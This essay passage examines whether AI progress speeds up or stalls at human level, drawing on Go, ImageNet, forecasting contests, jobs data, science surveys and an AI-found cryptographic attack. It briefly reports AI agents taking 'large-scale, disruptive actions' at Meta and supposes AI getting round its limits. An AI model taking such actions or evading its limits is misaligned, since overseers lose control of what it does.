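Go gives more support to the idea of a threshold. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo as a break in the trend, and it became famous for playing near the top of the human range. It beat Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Grace (2020) notes in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* that by October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 360 points in five months. However, DeepMind had changed its method, and the new version learned only by playing against itself. Computer chess had no such jump when it passed the best human player, so the change in method explains the gain better than reaching human level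 does.

In image labelling, whether progress slowed after AI passed untrained people depends on how progress is measured. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) gives the best program's error rate as 28.2% in 2010, 15.3% in 2012 and 4.5% in 2015. After AI passed untrained people in 2012, the error rate fell by 3.6 percentage points a year, compared with 6.5 before. But the share of errors removed each year rose from about a quarter to about a third. Progress slowed after AI passed a trained person in 2015. The human scores are weak evidence, because the untrained scores came from five people (the researchers and a few friends) and the trained score came from one person.

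Even the date when AI passed human performance can be doubtful. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) uses 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and won the title because Tinsley withdrew with cancer. For StarCraft, *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) uses a 2018 match in which DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a strong professional. The next year, AlphaStar ranked in the top 0.15% of 90,000 European players, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*, so more than a hundred people could have ranked above it. AlphaStar could also control the game faster and more accurately than any human. Korzekwa mostly agrees, in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019), with critics who thought this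 was why it won.

### Forecasting, where the crossing is under way

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the professionals' lead in each round:

| Round | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in points per question | 11.3 | 8.9 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 1.25 | 0.26 |

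In mid-2025 Metaculus saw no clear trend in these figures, and anyone who extrapolated them would have expected the professionals to stay well ahead. Nearly the whole gap then closed between two consecutive rounds. There are no figures from between those rounds, so we can't tell whether the bots improved all at once or gradually but quickly.

The professionals' latest lead is far too small to show that they were really better, and the change since spring could also be due to chance. It is too early to say whether the bots are slowing down at the human level or about to pass it.

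Other comparisons differ on who is ahead. In Wilson's individual ranking of bots and professionals, people hold the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier. But AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and AI.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found in July that several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. That comparison relies on extrapolation because the superforecasters last took part in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells human forecasts, replies in *Not So Fast* that AI has not matched superforecasters in its client work, though it admits the sample is small. De Neufville,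 a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that AI couldn't compete with the best people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville now thinks it is close.

### Is the human range narrow?

Yudkowsky gives a general reason to expect AI to cross the human range quickly, whatever happened in board games. In his 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on Read the Sequences, he contrasts two scales of intelligence. The everyday scale runs from the village idiot to Einstein. The scale he prefers puts both near the left-hand end, with the mouse and the chimpanzee, and continues far to the right. Bostrom took up the idea in *Superintelligence*, suggesting that the village idiot is probably closer to Einstein than Einstein is to a superintelligence.

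Bostrom compares human ability with what lies above it, and his comparison could be true however long AI takes to cross the human range. The crossing would be sudden only if that range were narrow relative to the speed of AI progress. In that case, according to AI Impacts' *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, AI would not spend years "employable but cognitively limited", and it would be superhuman before anyone noticed that it was nearly human.

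The main evidence that human intelligence spans a narrow range is that human brains are almost identical to one another compared with the brains of other animals. The enormous variation in people's performance is evidence against this. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* cites a 1957 study by William Shockley in which the top researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100.

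AI Impacts reconciles the two with an argument from genetics. Every generation has new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually, so people can share one brain design but have different faults in it. Similarly, two cars of the same model may differ only in a worn spark plug, yet one runs much better. An engineer who has never built a car may still find it hard to get from the worse one to the better one. The similarity of human brains is therefore weak evidence of how much work it takes to move an AI across the human range.

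Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) accepts that AI has taken decades to go from mediocre to brilliant in many fields, but argues that this explanation is incomplete. The gap between a mouse and an average person still seems far greater than that between an average person and Einstein, so we would expect AI to spend most of its time below human level.

Part of the answer may be that human beginners are close to the bottom of the scale at many tasks. *How broad is the human cognitive spectrum* similarly argues that typical practitioners are often much closer to complete novices than to the best. Chess and StarCraft programs could match human beginners almost as soon as they could play, so nearly all their progress was within the human range. By contrast, almost everyone is good at recognising objects. AI spent at least 14 years below the level of untrained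 people at this task, then took only three more to pass a trained person.

The range of human performance may therefore be wide for skills that people learn from scratch and narrow for skills that nearly everyone has. We have only one case of the second kind, and its human baselines are weak. Still, 49 years of computer chess is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks, because a chess champion differs from a beginner largely in years of practice, and Yudkowsky's claim is about differences between minds.

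#### Putting people on the same scale as AI

A more general test puts people and AI models on one scale. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* added human scores to the method behind the ECI, using mostly technical and scientific benchmarks:

| Group | Estimated ability | When AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
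| Expert in the subject | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (forecast) |

Crossing the whole range would take about five years, a tenth of the time it took in chess. Each of the first two steps is about one unit and took one to two years, so progress didn't obviously speed up or slow down at any of these levels.

However, the Lab got a sensible order only by leaving out eight benchmarks that are easy for people but hard for AI. When it included them, the average person scored higher than the experts, largely because the two groups had taken different tests.

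*A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), the Lab's follow-up, therefore estimates four separate skills. AI has passed every human group in scientific knowledge, though those tests reward breadth of recall more than the ability to do science. On long practical tasks, the best models had just reached the level of skilled generalists by the end of August. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed only the average person. The follow-up finds no sign of a slowdown, and progress on the practical tasks seems to be speeding up. But its estimates rest on only 6% of the possible scores, and four of its ten runs placed the human groups differently.

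*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* questions whether we can rank minds on a single scale. If we can't, the range of human ability has no single width, and we can only ask how long AI takes to cross the human range in a particular skill.

### When slightly better is worth far more

Steady progress can still make AI suddenly useful, just as gradual improvements to boats can suddenly make an island reachable. But AI Impacts expects the cost of reaching a known threshold to use up most of the gain.

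Suppose a system that answers customers' calls is worth $1 million a year to a company while staff have to check its answers, and $10 million once it can work alone. The company could pay up to $9 million more a year for a system that works alone without being worse off. If it pays $8 million more, the system is ten times as valuable, but the company's net gain only doubles, from $1 million to $2 million.

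The extra cost may not last. If it is mostly for computing, and falls fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, it will be $2 million the next year and $500,000 the year after. The net gain would then rise to $8 million and $9.5 million, so the high initial cost would spread the jump over two years but not remove it.

In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five AI systems ten research problems in mathematics. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, a more elaborate set-up built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. The two extra solutions cost over $900 each, compared with about $5 for each of the first seven. Costs have also fallen since the previous round, when the OpenAI model and ProofCouncil each solved two fewer problems, for $117 and $3,200 respectively.

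Net value also leaves out the effects on people who don't buy the system. If an employer replaces a worker paid $100,000 with a system that costs $90,000, the employer gains $10,000 and the worker loses the whole salary.

#### Overtaking the competition

Payoff thresholds could lie anywhere, so someone who expects one at the human level needs a further argument. AI Impacts describes an argument that doesn't depend on any level of intelligence being special in nature. People do most of the world's valuable work, so a machine that goes from slightly worse than people to slightly better could take over much of it at once.

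AI Impacts replies that people vary in skill, and a machine's advantage over any one person varies by task. Suppose 100 translators have skills spread evenly from 50 to 150, and clients switch to AI as soon as it is better. If AI improves by 10 points a year, it overtakes ten translators a year for ten years. If the translators' skills ranged only from 95 to 105, the same AI would overtake all of them in one year. The reply therefore depends on the human range being fairly wide, and AI Impacts says it would reconsider if the range proved very narrow. If AI took five years to pass through the human range, that would be too slow to call a jump, though still very fast for a labour market.

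Copying might make the change sharper, because training a human expert takes many years, whereas a developer can make thousands of copies of an AI once it exists. AI Impacts replies that all software can be copied easily, yet a new audio player causes no jump because it replaces a slightly worse one that everybody already has. It concludes that copying can amplify a jump but not create one. That seems right when software replaces other software, but it is less clear when software replaces people. A million copies of a system that isn't quite worth using in place of a worker may displace hardly anyone, while the same number of slightly better copies could displace many.

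Whether AI outperforms people also matters only where someone has to choose between them and the machine. In *Superhuman intelligence already exists*, Stafford points out that chess programs passed the best human two decades ago, yet more people play chess than ever. Bilalic and Vaci analysed 2.8 million decisions by elite players in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters* (2024), and argue that AI has improved human play rather than replacing it. But chess spectators want to watch people play, while someone who needs a contract translated usually cares only about the translation.

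### From capability to effects

In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's effects will be gradual even if its abilities improve suddenly. They say a new ability affects the economy only after companies have built useful products, trained staff and reorganised their work, and after laws and norms have adapted. Electricity, computing and the internet each took decades to spread. If AI reached human level overnight but only 4% of firms adopted it each year, full adoption would take 25 years, and economic data would show at most a change in slope.

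Narayanan and Kapoor also separate an AI's capability from the power that people give it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, which is a capability, and as ordering materials and directing experiments, which it can do only if people let it. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that ability alone, at any level, does not put AI beyond our control. They expect business incentives and regulation to discourage firms from deploying AI without oversight.

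Anthropic's decision to restrict Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners supports the distinction between capability and power, since the model's ability to find software flaws didn't by itself determine who could use it. Meta's experience is more mixed. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) summarises an August report that Meta abandoned a plan to cut some teams by 60% and rely on AI agents. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about agents as "drop-in replacements" for workers. But the report also describes agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions", so Meta had given them a good deal of power before it dropped the plan. The distinction also weakens if AI can get round its limits, because capability then helps determine power.

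#### Jobs

Layoffs attributed to AI look gradual so far. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers normally lay off or discharge well over a million people a month. Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend, which exceeds the number of layoffs companies attributed to AI.

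The count could be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because it leaves out jobs that employers never filled. AI Forecast Ledger lists a Stanford study that found a 19% fall in entry-level employment in fields affected by AI. If AI caused much of that fall, its effects on young workers have come much faster than the layoffs suggest.

Radiology shows how long AI's effects can lag behind its abilities. In 2015, AI became better than a trained person at labelling ordinary photographs, and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists. Another August report on the Ledger's list finds that AI has changed radiologists' work but not replaced them. Photographs are easier to label than medical scans, and a radiologist does more than label images. Both facts support Narayanan and Kapoor's view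 that a benchmark result is weak evidence of when a job will disappear.

#### Science

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that producing new findings is not the bottleneck in science. Codreanu and colleagues' survey of 637 US and UK scientists, reported in *AI in Science* (2026), gives this claim some support. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

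The effect on total output can be small if AI speeds up only part of the work. If a project takes 10 weeks of reading and analysis and 30 weeks of experiments, an AI that makes the first part ten times as fast shortens the project from 40 weeks to 31. Even if the first part took no time, the project would still take 30 weeks. In First Proof, a similar case from mathematics, each AI system had 24 hours to solve the ten problems, and thirty experts then met for two days to grade the answers.

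These are scientists' own estimates, and the backlog would also grow if AI were producing many more good ideas. If AI learns to run or replace experiments, the backlog could shrink quickly. For now, the survey suggests that superhuman performance at one stage of research doesn't necessarily transform the whole process.

### A withdrawal within a day

Some effects have come almost at once. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, Anthropic (2026) announced on July 28 that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after the announcement, according to PostQuantum.com's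 *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

None of Narayanan and Kapoor's causes of delay applied. Experts could check the result on paper, and nobody had to build a product, retrain staff or change a law. A single success was also enough, whereas a system that replaces an employee has to succeed every day.

HAWK is also the best support for the human-competition argument. Experts had already searched hard for weaknesses, so they had probably found the ones that were easy for them. An AI slightly worse than those experts in every way would have found nothing new, while a slightly better one could end the scheme's chances. The same reasoning applies to famous unsolved problems in mathematics. Where people have already done nearly everything they can, human level is a real threshold for AI's usefulness, even if its ability improves smoothly.

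In most work, AI's usefulness should grow gradually rather than jump when it passes human performance. For example, experts have never looked closely at most of the world's software, so an AI well below their level can still find flaws in it. An AI can also find what experts missed without being better than them overall, because it searches differently or can search for longer.

HAWK's designers could act so quickly because nobody was using it yet. If banks and governments had already adopted it, replacing it would probably have taken years, while an attacker could have exploited the weakness immediately.
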